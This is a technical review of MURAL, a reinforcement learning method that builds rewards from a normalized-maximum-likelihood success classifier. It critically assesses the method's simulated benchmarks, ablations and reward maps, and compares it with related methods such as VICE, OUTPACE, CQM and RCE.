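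Other recent work on normalized maximum likelihood (NML) concerns compressing whole datasets, where the obstacle is the normalizing sum. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the original NML code intractable for deep networks and instead uses *prequential coding*, which predicts each data point from the ones before it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also studies prequential codes, as a way to bound the description length of a trained network. For a success classifier, the obstacle is instead the computation needed for the refits.

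Some approximations are faster than amortized CNML, but no published timing compares them with meta-NML. In reinforcement learning, *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) kept meta-NML and its single gradient step. A last-layer or influence-function version would avoid meta-training but would have to recompute its summary of the data each time the classifier changed, which in MURAL is every epoch.

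## Simulated comparisons with other rewards

Li and colleagues tested MURAL, with its single gradient step, on seven simulated tasks. They gave it 150 success examples for each task and compared it with eight other ways of rewarding an agent.

The agents learned with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old steps from a replay buffer. SAC's settings were the same for every task. Because the agents all used the same algorithm, differences between them should come mostly from their rewards.

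| Task | What the classifier sees | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag maze (the S-shaped corridor) | 2 coordinates | within 0.5 of the goal |
| Spiral maze | 2 coordinates | within 0.5 of the goal |
| Sawyer arm pushes a puck | 5 numbers | puck within 0.05 |
| Sawyer arm opens a door | 4 numbers | within 0.035 radians |
| Sawyer arm lifts a ball | 7 numbers | ball within 0.06 |
| Ant robot crosses a maze | 15 numbers | within 5 of the goal |
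| Robotic hand moves an object | object's position only | object within 0.06 |

In the three maze tasks, the threshold refers to "maze distance", which is presumably measured along the corridors. The threshold for the ant is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the size of the ant's maze.

The tasks are difficult for different reasons. In the spiral maze, an inner wall can separate the agent from a goal that is very close in straight-line distance. The ball starts at a random place on the table and has to end up high above it, so an agent with an uninformative reward learns nothing until it happens to grasp and raise the ball. The ant has to control eight joint torques just to walk, and the hand has 16 degrees of freedom and sits on a moving arm.

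### What each rival reward tests

The most direct comparison is with VICE, which runs the same loop with an ordinary maximum likelihood classifier. If MURAL does better, its classifier is helping, but the comparison doesn't show whether it improves exploration, guidance or both.

Li and colleagues therefore added a novelty bonus to VICE. In the mazes they used an "oracle" bonus based on inverse visit counts. For the manipulation tasks they used *random network distillation* (RND), in which one network learns to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The first network predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, and its error is the bonus. These comparisons test one of the main claims for MURAL, that a single CNML score works better than a plain classifier reward plus a novelty bonus.

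Two more methods in the comparison explore without using the success examples. One rewards curiosity, measured as error in predicting what happens next, and the other estimates the density of the agent's visits in each region. The paper doesn't say whether these agents also received a reward for the task. If they didn't, their low success rates would be unsurprising, since an agent rewarded only for novelty has no reason to stay at the goal after reaching it.

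*Dynamical distance learning* (DDL) takes an approach closer to MURAL's. It trains a network to predict how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, and the reward is the negative of the predicted number of steps to the goal. Unlike straight-line distance, this measure can take walls into account. DDL received the true goal state instead of the 150 examples. Until the agent has reached the goal, though, the network has to extrapolate from paths that ended elsewhere.

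The last two rewards also rely on knowing the goal. The sparse reward is given only for success, and the Euclidean reward is based on the straight-line distance to the goal. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues map both over a maze. The sparse reward gives no signal until the agent reaches the goal, and the Euclidean reward has misleading peaks beside the walls.

### MURAL learned faster than VICE, but by how much?

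The results are curves of success rate during training, averaged over five random seeds. The paper has no table of final success rates, and its text compares the methods without giving numbers for individual tasks.

The claims also vary in strength. The caption of the curves states that MURAL outperforms the earlier goal-reaching and exploration methods on all seven tasks. The main text states only that MURAL often reaches better final performance than most of them and learns more efficiently than VICE and DDL. Robohub makes a stronger claim, that MURAL solves all the tasks. The main text's claim is the safest to rely on, and it allows that another method may match MURAL's final success rate on some tasks.

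Robohub gives the clearest account of a single task, the zigzag maze. It reports that an agent trained on a regularized plain classifier stayed at a false peak in the reward beside the last wall and never explored further, whereas MURAL's agent got past it. For the ant and the hand, Li and colleagues say only that MURAL scales to their larger state and action spaces.

MURAL had its smallest lead over the Euclidean reward. It "generally outperforms" that reward according to the main text, but performs comparably or better according to the caption. Even a tie would be a good result for MURAL, because the Euclidean reward is computed from the known goal, while MURAL learns only from the examples of success. A tie would be least surprising on the door task, where the arm already has a hook for opening the door and nothing blocks the door's path.

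Li and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who knew more about a task could improve on the Euclidean reward. They already had a better measure for the mazes, where they used maze distance to decide whether an agent had succeeded. Rewarding an agent for reducing that distance would have shown how fast SAC can learn with a nearly ideal reward. Without that comparison, the experiment ranks the rewards but doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

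Learning "efficiently" here means needing less practice, not less computing. For the ant, an epoch of 1,000 steps takes 74 seconds with MURAL and 37 with a plain classifier, so VICE could take twice as many steps in the same time. On a physical robot, practice is usually scarcer than computing, so comparing the methods by steps is reasonable. In a fast simulator, MURAL's advantage would be smaller.

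### Five runs can settle only large differences

The shading around each curve shows one standard deviation across the five runs. Suppose two methods differ by 15 percentage points and each has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is then

√(20²/5 + 20²/5) ≈ 12.6 points,

so the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error.

Averages can also hide that some runs succeed while others fail. In a maze, an agent tends either to find the way through or to get stuck, so it makes sense to count the successful runs. If two rewards are equally good and five of the ten runs succeed, MURAL would get all five successes by chance only once in 252 cases, but it would get at least four about one time in ten.

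Five seeds are therefore enough to show that MURAL solves a maze where VICE always gets stuck, but they are weak evidence for a small lead. The comparison with the Euclidean reward probably includes several small leads.

### Getting closer without succeeding

Li and colleagues also plotted each agent's distance from the goal over time. Several competing methods seem to make steady progress on this measure, but the success rates show that many of them were stuck in local optima.

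The two measures can differ widely on the door task, where the door must travel 30 to 45 degrees in each attempt. An agent that always stops at 40 degrees, 5 degrees short of the target, closes 83% to 89% of the initial gap but never succeeds, because success requires finishing within two degrees of the target.

Success rates are better evidence than average distances of whether a reward leads the agent all the way to the goal, though distances can still show whether it provides any guidance. VICE's average distance of 0.64 metres in Fu and colleagues' ant task could mean that the ant stopped short every time, or that it succeeded in most runs and failed badly in the others.

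### Did the rivals get a fair chance?

Li and colleagues list the settings they tried for four of the methods. If they tried every combination, the number of candidates for each task was as follows.

| Task | MURAL | VICE | VICE plus novelty bonus | DDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag and spiral mazes | 4 | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| Ant | 8 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Puck, ball and hand | 6 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Door | 12 | 12 | 18 | 4 |

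Li and colleagues tuned VICE with options that included both weight decay and mixup, the usual ways of smoothing a classifier, and chose weight decay for at least four of the seven tasks. In those tasks, MURAL was compared with a plain classifier that already had some protection from vanishing reward.

The counts don't show whether the ranges were wide enough. In both mazes and the ant task, the final runs used a weight of 0.25 on the plain classifier reward, relative to the count bonus. This was the lowest of the three values tried (0.25, 0.5 and 1), so an even lower one might have worked better. Some of MURAL's own settings were also at the edge of their ranges, including the width of the distance kernel for the door, so this problem doesn't clearly favour either method.

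Network size is a more serious concern. Li and colleagues chose between 512 and 2,048 units for each of the two hidden layers in MURAL's classifier, and used the larger size, which has 16 times as many weights between the hidden layers, for at least four tasks. The paper doesn't give the size of VICE's classifier or report any attempt to vary it. A larger network might not have helped VICE, since it can separate successes from failures even more sharply, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it would have.

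MURAL also has the distance kernel, which VICE lacks, and the kernel's width encodes some knowledge about which distances matter in each task. The form of the reward may differ as well. Because of these differences, MURAL's lead over VICE can't be credited to the two refits alone. Some of the paper's ablations, which remove one part at a time, help separate the effects.

The paper doesn't report tuning ranges for the curiosity and density methods, or whether the runs used to choose settings were separate from the final five. Choosing the best of several noisy runs and then reporting those same runs would make every tuned method look better than it is, and the methods with more candidate settings would gain the most.

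### Small states and a helpful view of the hand task

In every task except the ant task, MURAL's classifier received at most seven numbers, which described the task directly. It never had to work from images, unlike the classifiers of Singh and colleagues.

This difference matters for a method with a distance kernel. Door angles that are numerically close are also physically close, but in raw pixels, two photographs of an open door under different lighting may be farther apart than photographs of an open and a closed door under the same lighting. A learned image representation might restore a useful distance, but the experiment doesn't test one.

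The hand task is probably the most complex of the seven for the policy, which has to coordinate the arm and all the fingers. But the classifier receives only the object's position, which Li and colleagues call "privileged access". They gave the rival methods the same information, so the comparison remains fair.

But with this choice, the experimenters removed much of the exploration problem that CNML is supposed to solve, because they steered the agent away from the many unfamiliar states that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the hand tries ten new finger poses without touching the object. If the classifier's input included the fingers, it could treat these as ten unfamiliar states and score each near one half. With only the object as input, all ten poses count as visits to the same state, and the counting rule gives that state a reward of 1/12. The agent can then reach a new, higher-scoring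 state only by moving the object.

The ant task is the only test of MURAL's classifier on a state with more than seven dimensions. Success there is encouraging because each epoch's negatives cover such a large space only sparsely, but the evidence comes from five runs of one task.

### The missing frozen classifier

None of the classifiers in the comparison was frozen. VICE and MURAL both retrain on the agent's own states, which is the main defence against exploitation. The experiment can therefore show that MURAL handles vanishing or misleading rewards better, but it can't show that CNML prevents an agent from exploiting falsely high scores outside the training data.

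VICE's failure in the zigzag maze comes closest to exploitation of the reward. The agent settled at a false peak because the classifier smoothed its scores across a wall. The classifier did not lack data, since the program had already labelled those positions as failures. They scored well only compared with the rest of the corridor.

A direct test would have taken little effort, because the simulator records whether each state is a real success. Li and colleagues could have counted how often their trained agents received a high reward in a failed state, both for MURAL and for a frozen classifier with and without CNML. This comparison would also have separated the effect of refitting the classifier from that of the on-policy negatives.

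### Would another measure of uncertainty do as well?

All the rival classifiers use maximum likelihood. The comparison does not include an *ensemble*, which averages the scores of several networks trained from different starting points. It also does not include *dropout*, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, or any other Bayesian approximation.

An ensemble could produce a pattern similar to CNML's. Suppose five networks all learn that a visited corridor is a failure, but the data don't determine their scores for an unvisited corner. If three score it near 1 and two near 0, the average is about 0.6, and the agent has a reason to go there. After it does, the negatives lower all five scores. But the networks might all score the corner near 0 by chance, and the ensemble would then fail where CNML's refits would not. How often that happens would have to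 be measured in an experiment.

Robohub mentions that a Bayesian approach from earlier work often scaled poorly on these problems, but gives no figures. So the results support the claim that a classifier that accounts for uncertainty can beat one that doesn't, but they don't show that normalized maximum likelihood is the best way to account for it.

Some methods do not use a success classifier. SQIL, developed for imitation learning, gives a reward of 1 in the example states and 0 in all others. Eysenbach and colleagues compared SQIL and VICE with their own method, RCE, which learns a policy from success examples without first learning a reward. MURAL's experiments include neither SQIL nor RCE. The absence of RCE is easier to excuse because it appeared only in March 2021, the same year as MURAL.

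Later results suggest that SQIL is a serious competitor. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) compared SQIL, DAC and RCE in one framework, in which the agent also practises simpler auxiliary tasks. SQIL learned more efficiently than DAC, which trains a discriminator much as VICE does, and reached higher final performance than RCE. The comparison with RCE is somewhat uneven because the SQIL version used an added penalty on value estimates and the RCE version did not.

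### No independent replication found

A limited search found no independent replication of MURAL's results and no later benchmark that reports numbers for it, so all the comparative evidence found for MURAL as a complete algorithm comes from the team that developed it. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* reuses meta-NML but does not include MURAL among its seven baselines. The paper says it excludes such methods because they learn to reach only the example states they are given, whereas its own agent has to reach arbitrary goals.

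Other researchers could check most of the comparison. *Official code for MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) provides the settings and a script for running MURAL on six of the seven tasks. The hand task is missing because its simulation code is private. The instructions include no commands for running the rival methods, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to work out that part from the code and the paper.

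## Ablations and reward maps: separating guidance from exploration

The main benchmark can't show whether MURAL beat VICE through better exploration, better guidance or both. Smaller experiments by Li and colleagues, using special mazes, reward maps and ablations, help separate the two.

### Splitting the score in two

A useful way to divide the CNML score comes from *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*. Its method, OUTPACE, uses the meta-NML score r to choose places for an agent to practise reaching. It measures uncertainty as 1 − |1 − 2r|, which is highest at r = 0.5. Choosing by uncertainty alone would be an uninformed search, so OUTPACE adds a guidance term, which is r − 0.5 above one half and zero below it. With the default weight of 4 on this term, the total is

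1 − |1 − 2r| + 4 max(r − 0.5, 0) = 2r,

which is just twice the score that MURAL uses as its reward.

| Score r | Uncertainty part | Guidance part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Under this split, a state's reward counts entirely as uncertainty until its score passes one half. When the classifier treats each state independently, as in the visit-count theorem, no state outside the success examples scores above one half. But the split is partly a matter of definition. If the score rose from 0.1 to 0.4 on the way to the goal, an agent could follow that increase even though the split counts it as uncertainty.

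With a lower weight on the guidance term, OUTPACE could still explore most of the reachable space, but not the area near the success examples. So guidance mattered mainly for the last part of the way to those examples. OUTPACE also favours places that take many steps to reach from the start, so the CNML score was not the only cause of the wider search.

### Does the agent search more widely?

Li and colleagues plotted where MURAL and VICE agents went in a maze as training progressed. The VICE agent got stuck at positions close to the success examples in straight-line distance. The MURAL agent got past these positions and visited much more of the maze.

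We would expect this wide coverage if CNML encouraged exploration, but it is also partly a result of success, because any agent that reaches the end of an S-shaped corridor must travel its whole length. Comparing coverage before either agent first reached the goal would avoid this confound.

By the end of training, the MURAL agent had covered only around 70% of the state space. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of guidance, because the agent favoured states that brought it closer to success and ignored others.

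A blind search could also leave 30% unvisited if it stopped when it found the goal. With balanced sampling, an agent that stays among the success examples keeps getting a reward of about one half, and no unfamiliar place gives a higher one. So it has little incentive to finish exploring, even if it found the examples by luck. Li and colleagues don't report the coverage of an agent with a count bonus, which would have been a helpful comparison.

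A maze with four equal arms would be a better test. If the success examples are at the end of one arm, a blind search enters that arm first a quarter of the time and tries 2.5 arms on average. An agent with useful guidance should do better than that over many runs.

### Scrambling the coordinates

To remove guidance, Li and colleagues divided the zigzag maze into a 16-by-16 grid and shuffled the coordinates. Two neighbouring cells could then have coordinates from opposite corners, so a cell's coordinates no longer showed how close it was to the goal. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE did not solve it.

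This is the best evidence that MURAL's reward helps exploration, because the gain here did not come from a reward that rises smoothly towards the goal. The result also fits the visit-count theorem, under which CNML becomes a count bonus when states share no features.

The distance kernel would barely have interfered. If the shuffled maze kept the original 8-by-8 coordinates and the kernel width of 0.5, adjacent coordinates would be 0.5 apart, so a visit to one cell would count as only a tenth of a visit to a cell with adjacent coordinates.

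But the grid's small size also suited the method. It has at most 256 cells, and each round of training draws 1,024 negatives, which is at least four per cell if the visits are evenly spread. In a large state space, a sample of that size would miss many visited states, and they would look new again.

The number of runs also limits the conclusion. If there were five per method, as in the main benchmark, "most" means three or four runs. Suppose VICE failed in all five. If the two rewards were equally good, MURAL would get all three successes by chance one time in 12, or all four one time in 42.

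In this maze, Li and colleagues compared MURAL only with VICE and a sparse reward. We therefore know that CNML explored better than a plain classifier, but not whether it would explore better than one with an ordinary count bonus. The theorem suggests the two should be close.

MURAL did better with the original coordinates, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that guidance also matters. But shuffling the coordinates may also have made the policy harder to learn. If the policy also received the shuffled coordinates, it could no longer generalize from the best action in one cell to a likely good action in the next. Giving the shuffled coordinates to the classifier and the original ones to the policy would show how much of the drop came from the reward.

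### Rewards that the examples leave out

In another maze, the agent starts in the middle. Li and colleagues supplied five success examples on the far left. They also placed five reward regions on the right, which were closer to the start and not included in the examples.

MURAL's agent first moved towards the examples but kept exploring in both directions. It found the hidden rewards and then concentrated on the right side, where rewards were easier to reach. VICE's agent ignored the right half and got stuck near the bottom left corner. An agent trained with only the sparse reward generally failed to find the goals.

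The agent must have received the hidden rewards in addition to its classifier reward, because the classifier reward alone could not keep it in a hidden region. Such a region contains no success examples, so its CNML score falls with each visit. The experiment therefore shows that CNML can help an agent find an existing reward, but not that it can recognise a kind of success the user forgot to include in the examples.

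An agent that followed the examples faithfully would have spent less time on the right. The detour helped the CNML agent because Li and colleagues had put something there, but the CNML score would have led to the same detour if the right side had been empty. So this result is good evidence for exploration and, if anything, slight evidence that guidance was weak enough for the agent to wander. Again, the comparison lacks an agent with a count bonus.

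### Reward maps for lifting a ball

The main evidence for guidance is a set of reward maps from the task in which the Sawyer arm lifts a ball. Li and colleagues plotted the reward at several heights and marked the average position of the ball in the success examples. MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards that position, while the maximum likelihood classifier's had a sharp boundary with little slope on either side. Li and colleagues conclude that MURAL could guide the robot to raise the ball to heights it had never reached.

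The slope is real, but it may come from the distance kernel in MURAL's classifier rather than from the refits. The kernel's width for this task was 0.6, ten times the distance that counts as success.

Suppose every visited state has the ball on the table, every success example has it 0.3 units higher, and nothing else differs. With 1,024 visited states and 1,024 success examples, the soft-count formula from the section on meta-learning gives rewards of 0.24 on the table, 0.41 at a height of 0.1, 0.59 at 0.2, and 0.76 at 0.3. The reward rises smoothly with height, even at heights the ball has never reached.

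Removing the one success and one failure that CNML in effect adds to the counts leaves a plain classifier reward, the weighted fraction of nearby points that are successes. This changes each of the four rewards by less than 0.001. With this much data within the kernel's reach, CNML's allowance for uncertainty has almost no effect, and the kernel produces the whole slope.

The calculation shows that maps like the published ones could appear without NML. MURAL uses a neural network rather than this formula, so the kernel may not be what produced the published maps.

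The maps also provide little information about grasping the ball, the hardest part of the task. The classifier receives the positions of the hand and the ball, which are both high above the table in a success. When the hand is touching the ball on the table, each has 0.3 units to rise, and the state is 0.42 units from success in a straight line. If the hand rises without the ball, the distance falls to 0.3. A reward based on nearness would therefore favour lifting an empty hand over reaching for the ball, and the agent would have to discover by exploring that lifting an empty hand does not lead to success.

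### Kernel, network or unfinished refit?

Network smoothness could also make the CNML score rise towards the goal. For the score to rise, the success label must fit some states better than others without fitting them perfectly, and how well it fits depends on the network.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues show the count-based map of the maze beside one from deep networks with the full, slow refits. They describe the CNML reward in this maze as accurate and well shaped. If full refits with a network do give a slope, it can't come only from stopping after one gradient step.

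But the earlier comparison of one gradient step with several suggests that the slope comes from stopping the refit early. Extra steps moved the scores towards the count-based scores, which are flat across unvisited cells.

These results are compatible if "exact CNML" means two different things. The count-based version treats each cell separately, while the slow version refits a network that shares parameters across cells. The corridor example showed that restricting the classifier preserves a slope. So the guidance seems to depend on choices about the network and its training that the CNML formula does not specify.

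### Taking the success examples out

In one ablation, Li and colleagues trained the CNML classifier on states the agent had visited, without any success examples. They then added its score to the reward from a plain classifier trained with those examples. The combined reward could still provide CNML's novelty bonus and whatever guidance the plain classifier had, but it performed poorly.

If each state were learned independently of the others, this ablation should have made little difference. At a visited state outside the examples, the plain classifier gives zero and CNML gives 1/(N + 2) after N visits, so their sum equals the reward in full MURAL. At a success state with ten examples and ten visits, the combined reward would be 0.58, compared with 0.50 for MURAL, which makes it, if anything, slightly better at keeping the agent at the goal.

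The large drop in performance must therefore have another cause, most likely how the success examples affect the scores of other states. This makes the ablation the best evidence that MURAL does more than count visits.

The ablation doesn't prove that NML is responsible. Removing the success examples from the CNML classifier also removes them from the distance kernel, which would otherwise spread their influence to nearby states. Li and colleagues don't mention a kernel for the plain classifier, so the ablation may show only that success examples work better with a kernel.

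The novelty bonus may also have become worse. When every training label is a failure, a network can fit the data by predicting failure everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. The only counterexample is the single success label that CNML adds at the state being scored. Li and colleagues could have checked for this problem by plotting the ablated score against the visit counts.

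The relative size of the two rewards also matters. The paper lists several weights tried on the classifier reward for VICE with a count bonus in the mazes, but it lists no such search for the ablation, which might have done better with a different balance.

### Leaving out meta-training

Another ablation kept the single gradient step but dropped the meta-training that prepares the network for it. Performance was much worse.

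Without meta-training, one step barely changes the score, so the reward should be close to that of a plain classifier. If that is why the ablated agent failed, the result supports the idea that allowing for uncertainty matters.

However, meta-training also determines what the starting network has learned about the task, so without it the network might be a poor classifier even before the adaptation step. Comparing the ablated rewards with those of a fully trained plain classifier would show whether the ablation removed only the uncertainty or most of the useful signal. The current result shows that MURAL needs meta-training, but it doesn't show that meta-training reproduces CNML accurately.

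OUTPACE gives an independent reason to doubt the accuracy of meta-NML's uncertainty estimates. When its agent chose practice goals by the CNML score alone, progress was unstable. OUTPACE traced this to numerical errors in meta-NML that made some explored states score as uncertain, particularly near the starting point and the edges of the explored region. Adding the estimate of travel time from the start compensated for these errors. MURAL has no such correction, so its agent could receive a bonus for revisiting explored states.

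### When the goal is behind a wall

Nearness to the goal can mislead an agent in a maze, like the one in Robohub's account that stayed beside the last wall.

A small calculation shows how CNML can get the agent moving again. Suppose the success examples are all at one point behind a wall. Point A is on the near side of the wall, 0.5 units from the examples in a straight line. The way around the wall first leads away from the goal, through an unvisited point B that is 2 units from A and 2.5 from the examples. The table uses the soft-count formula with a kernel width of 0.5 and 1,024 points of each class, and it ignores any visits near B. The last column is the weighted fraction of successes without CNML's added counts.

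| Share of negatives at A | CNML at A | CNML at B | Plain fraction at A and at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

At first, the CNML reward draws the agent to A, on the wrong side of the wall, just as a smoothed plain classifier would. The reward at A falls as the agent keeps visiting it. Once A makes up slightly more than a tenth of the negative examples, the reward is higher at B.

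Without CNML, the reward at A falls just as fast, but B gets the same score as A throughout, because the plain fraction depends only on the relative weights of successes and failures, however small both are. CNML's added counts keep B's score near one half because there is hardly any data around it. This gives the agent a reason to leave A, and later to move on from B to the next unfamiliar stretch.

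How long this takes depends on the replay buffer. If the buffer holds 10,000 earlier steps from elsewhere, about 1,100 steps at A are enough, a little over one round of training. If it already holds its maximum of 500,000 steps, the agent must spend about 50,000 steps at A, or 50 rounds. The agent also has to reach B or a similar place by chance before it can learn from the higher reward there.

In this example, guidance leads the agent into the trap and exploration gets it out. MURAL's success in mazes with such traps is therefore evidence that the agent explored, but not that the reward pointed along the correct path.

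### Controls that would settle the question

**The same kernel on a plain classifier.** The simplest version uses no network, and its reward is the weighted fraction of successes among the 2,048 sampled points. A second version adds one success and one failure to the counts. Any difference between the two agents would come from this allowance for uncertainty. The wall calculation predicts a large difference in the mazes, while the ball calculation predicts almost no difference in the slope of the reward. If the second version matched MURAL on all tasks, these results would not require the network or the meta-training.

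Running exact CNML is practical on a small maze. At 15.19 seconds per state, scoring all 256 cells of the gridded maze takes about 65 minutes, so updating the scores every tenth round for 100 rounds would take about 11 hours per run. An experiment could train agents on one-step scores, ten-step scores and full refits, each with ordinary and shuffled coordinates. If guidance comes from NML itself, then with ordinary coordinates, full refits should do at least as well as one-step scores. If it comes from stopping the refit early, performance should fall towards that of a count bonus as the number of steps grows.

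A fair comparison with MURAL would give the ensemble the same network sizes, kernel and number of tuning attempts.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) ran the closest published test in *Diversify & Conquer*. They train a network with two or more outputs, called heads, on visited states and success examples, and penalize the heads for agreeing on points drawn from the whole state space. With two heads, an unfamiliar state tends to get a 0 from one and a 1 from the other, so the average is near 0 for visited states, 1 for successes and 0.5 for unexplored states. These values are similar to CNML's but require no refitting at scoring time.

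Cho and colleagues use this average as the reward and also choose intermediate goals for the agent to practise. In their spiral maze, performance fell when they removed the intermediate goals and kept the reward. In a pushing task, it fell when they replaced the reward with a sparse one. So a reward of this kind is useful without NML, but it did not lead their agent efficiently through a complicated maze on its own.

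This doesn't show whether NML is better than an ensemble. Their heads are trained to disagree, unlike those of an ordinary ensemble, and their comparison doesn't include MURAL. Other researchers could compare the two directly using Li and colleagues' published code.

All these experiments should measure guidance separately from success. Before an agent first reaches the goal, the experimenter could check how well the rewards of unvisited cells correlate with their remaining path length to the goal. A count bonus would show no correlation. A reward based on straight-line distance would correlate well in open space but poorly behind walls.

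The evidence that MURAL helps exploration is fairly strong in small mazes, where it found goals that a plain classifier missed, even when the coordinates were meaningless. There is little reason yet to think that it explores better than a well-tuned count bonus. The evidence that MURAL as a complete algorithm provides guidance is moderate and comes mostly from the ball maps and the ablation without success examples. The evidence that NML is the source of that guidance is weak, because the kernel and the network could explain both results.

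## Evidence from other algorithms and physical robots

MURAL uses the same score to attract the agent to a state and to reward it for being there. Other algorithms use separate components for these two functions, which makes it easier to see what CNML contributes to each.

### OUTPACE: choosing what to practise

OUTPACE, the method in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, uses the CNML score only to choose practice goals. It trains the policy on a different reward, based on travel time.

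As the section on ablations showed, its default uncertainty and guidance terms add up to twice MURAL's score r. OUTPACE takes the logarithm of this sum and adds a term for travel time, so in effect it picks the visited states with the highest

log r(s) + L f(s).

Here f is a learned function that rises with the number of steps from the start, and L is its weight. The program trains f to be high at the practice goals and low at other visited states, with a penalty if f changes by more than 1 per step. If f stays within that limit, the difference between its values at the goal and the start can't exceed the average number of steps the policy takes between them. The policy's reward is f(s) − f(goal), which rises towards zero as the agent approaches the practice goal.

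The travel-time term can strongly affect the total. In five of the six tasks, L was 0.02, so a state 50 steps farther from the start can gain up to 1 in the total, as much as if r were multiplied by 2.7. In a task where an arm pushes a peg, L was 2, so a single extra step can make up for an r seven times lower. These are upper limits, because f may rise by less than 1 per step.

The other tasks were three mazes for a point robot, a maze for the ant, and one in which the arm had to pick up the peg and place it. With five seeds per task, OUTPACE was the only method whose practice goals moved consistently from the start to the success examples. Several of the seven other methods never succeeded on some tasks. However, six of the seven learned from a sparse reward, while OUTPACE had its travel-time reward. OUTPACE also did worse with a sparse reward, so part of its lead probably came from the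 travel-time reward. The comparison did not include MURAL, so the results don't show which method's use of CNML works better.

Progress was unstable with the CNML score alone, and the ablations show that travel time alone wasn't enough either. The practice goals often got stuck because f is reliable only where the agent has been and can have a false peak inside the explored region.

Separating the two jobs makes errors in the CNML score less harmful. A MURAL agent can stay in a state with a falsely high score and collect reward there until retraining lowers the score. The same error in OUTPACE sends the agent to practise reaching a place it has already visited, which wastes some attempts but doesn't change the task. OUTPACE is therefore good evidence that CNML scores help choose where to explore, but it provides little evidence about whether they make a good reward.

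In a further test, the trained agents had to reach goals spread evenly over the whole space. They did well in the mazes but worse in the arm tasks, where the practice goals had settled on the success examples before the arm had covered the table. This is some evidence that the search was guided, though the guidance could have come from either CNML or travel time.

### The successors drop CNML

The Seoul National University group behind OUTPACE published two follow-up methods in 2023. Neither uses CNML.

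In the first, Diversify and Conquer, Cho and colleagues replaced the refits with classifier heads that disagree in unfamiliar places. They also fixed a problem with success examples that are in several separate places. An ordinary success classifier gives a high score near any of them, so the program can stop once the agent reaches the first group. OUTPACE's travel-time term made this worse because it kept favouring a direction once the agent had gone far that way. They instead conditioned the classifier on one success example at a time and matched each example with its own practice goal.

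The experiments used six simulated tasks, each with two to four groups of examples. The proposed method was the only one that consistently reached the examples, while OUTPACE's practice goals collapsed towards a single direction. This was a hard test for OUTPACE, whose own experiments had used one group per task.

Adding a travel-time term to the new method made no significant difference. OUTPACE needed that term to compensate for errors in meta-NML, so the disagreeing heads may be better at telling explored places from unexplored ones. They are also faster than meta-NML, because scoring a state takes one pass through the network and no gradient steps. But the conditioning and the matching changed too, so we can't attribute the improvement to the heads alone.

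The heads also have weaknesses. Training penalizes the *mutual information* between them, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's, on points drawn uniformly from the state space. This penalty encourages disagreement but doesn't guarantee it, because two heads that both classify almost every unfamiliar state as a failure would also have very little mutual information. Uniform sampling also requires the designer to know the limits of the state space in advance, and Cho and colleagues expect difficulty with images.

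The paper's main text and pseudocode use the average of the heads as the reward, but according to its appendix, the agents learned from a sparse reward. This leaves some doubt about how well the average works as a reward, which is the use most similar to MURAL's.

The second successor, *CQM* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023), went back to counting visits. A network converts each observation into the nearest of a limited set of learned codes, and each code stands for a landmark. A landmark's uncertainty is 1/(μ + ε), where μ is its share of recent visits and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

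Lee and colleagues say that uncertainty from meta-learned classifiers becomes less effective for identifying unexplored areas as the goal space gains dimensions. They also say that OUTPACE performs well only when a person has chosen a small goal space for it, such as horizontal position. In MURAL's robotic hand task, the classifier was similarly given only the object's position.

This change seems natural given the visit-count theorem. If the classifier treated each landmark separately, CNML would rank landmarks without success examples in the same order as 1/(μ + ε), so it would require more computation without changing which landmark looks most novel.

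The agent then needs another source of guidance. CQM gives priority to landmarks that are many steps from the start, and as the states the agent visits begin to overlap with the real goals, CQM increasingly assigns those goals directly. Lee and colleagues claim that CQM was the only one of the ten methods they tried that remained reliable as the observations gained dimensions, including with camera images.

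*Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent paper on practice goals, fits a probability density model instead of a success classifier. It uses the model both to generate goals and to judge how likely the agent is to reach them. It reports faster learning than with goals drawn uniformly, a much weaker baseline than OUTPACE.

### Predicting future success directly

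The classifiers discussed so far estimate whether the current state is a success. In recursive classification of examples (RCE), Eysenbach and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether the agent will succeed later. The policy chooses actions with a high predicted chance of success, without a separate reward.

The classifier C takes a state and an action. Its odds, C/(1 − C), estimate the discounted probability of future success, in which later successes count for less. Training uses two kinds of data:

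1. Success examples get the label 1, with a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor.
2. For each step in the replay buffer, the program computes the odds w at the next state. The current state and action then get the label γw/(1 + γw), with a weight of 1 + γw.

If γ is 0.99 and the odds at the next state are 0.5, the label is 0.33, which corresponds to odds of 0.495. Each step farther from success therefore lowers the odds by 1%.

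This way, estimates of success spread backwards along steps the agent has taken. A position beside a wall gets a low estimate if the way around the wall is long, even when the goal is just on the other side. MURAL's distance kernel doesn't account for the wall, because it measures straight-line distance.

If the agent has never come near success, RCE's estimated odds of success may be close to zero at every next state, and any guidance has to come from how the network generalizes. RCE also has no bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so it addresses guidance much more directly than exploration.

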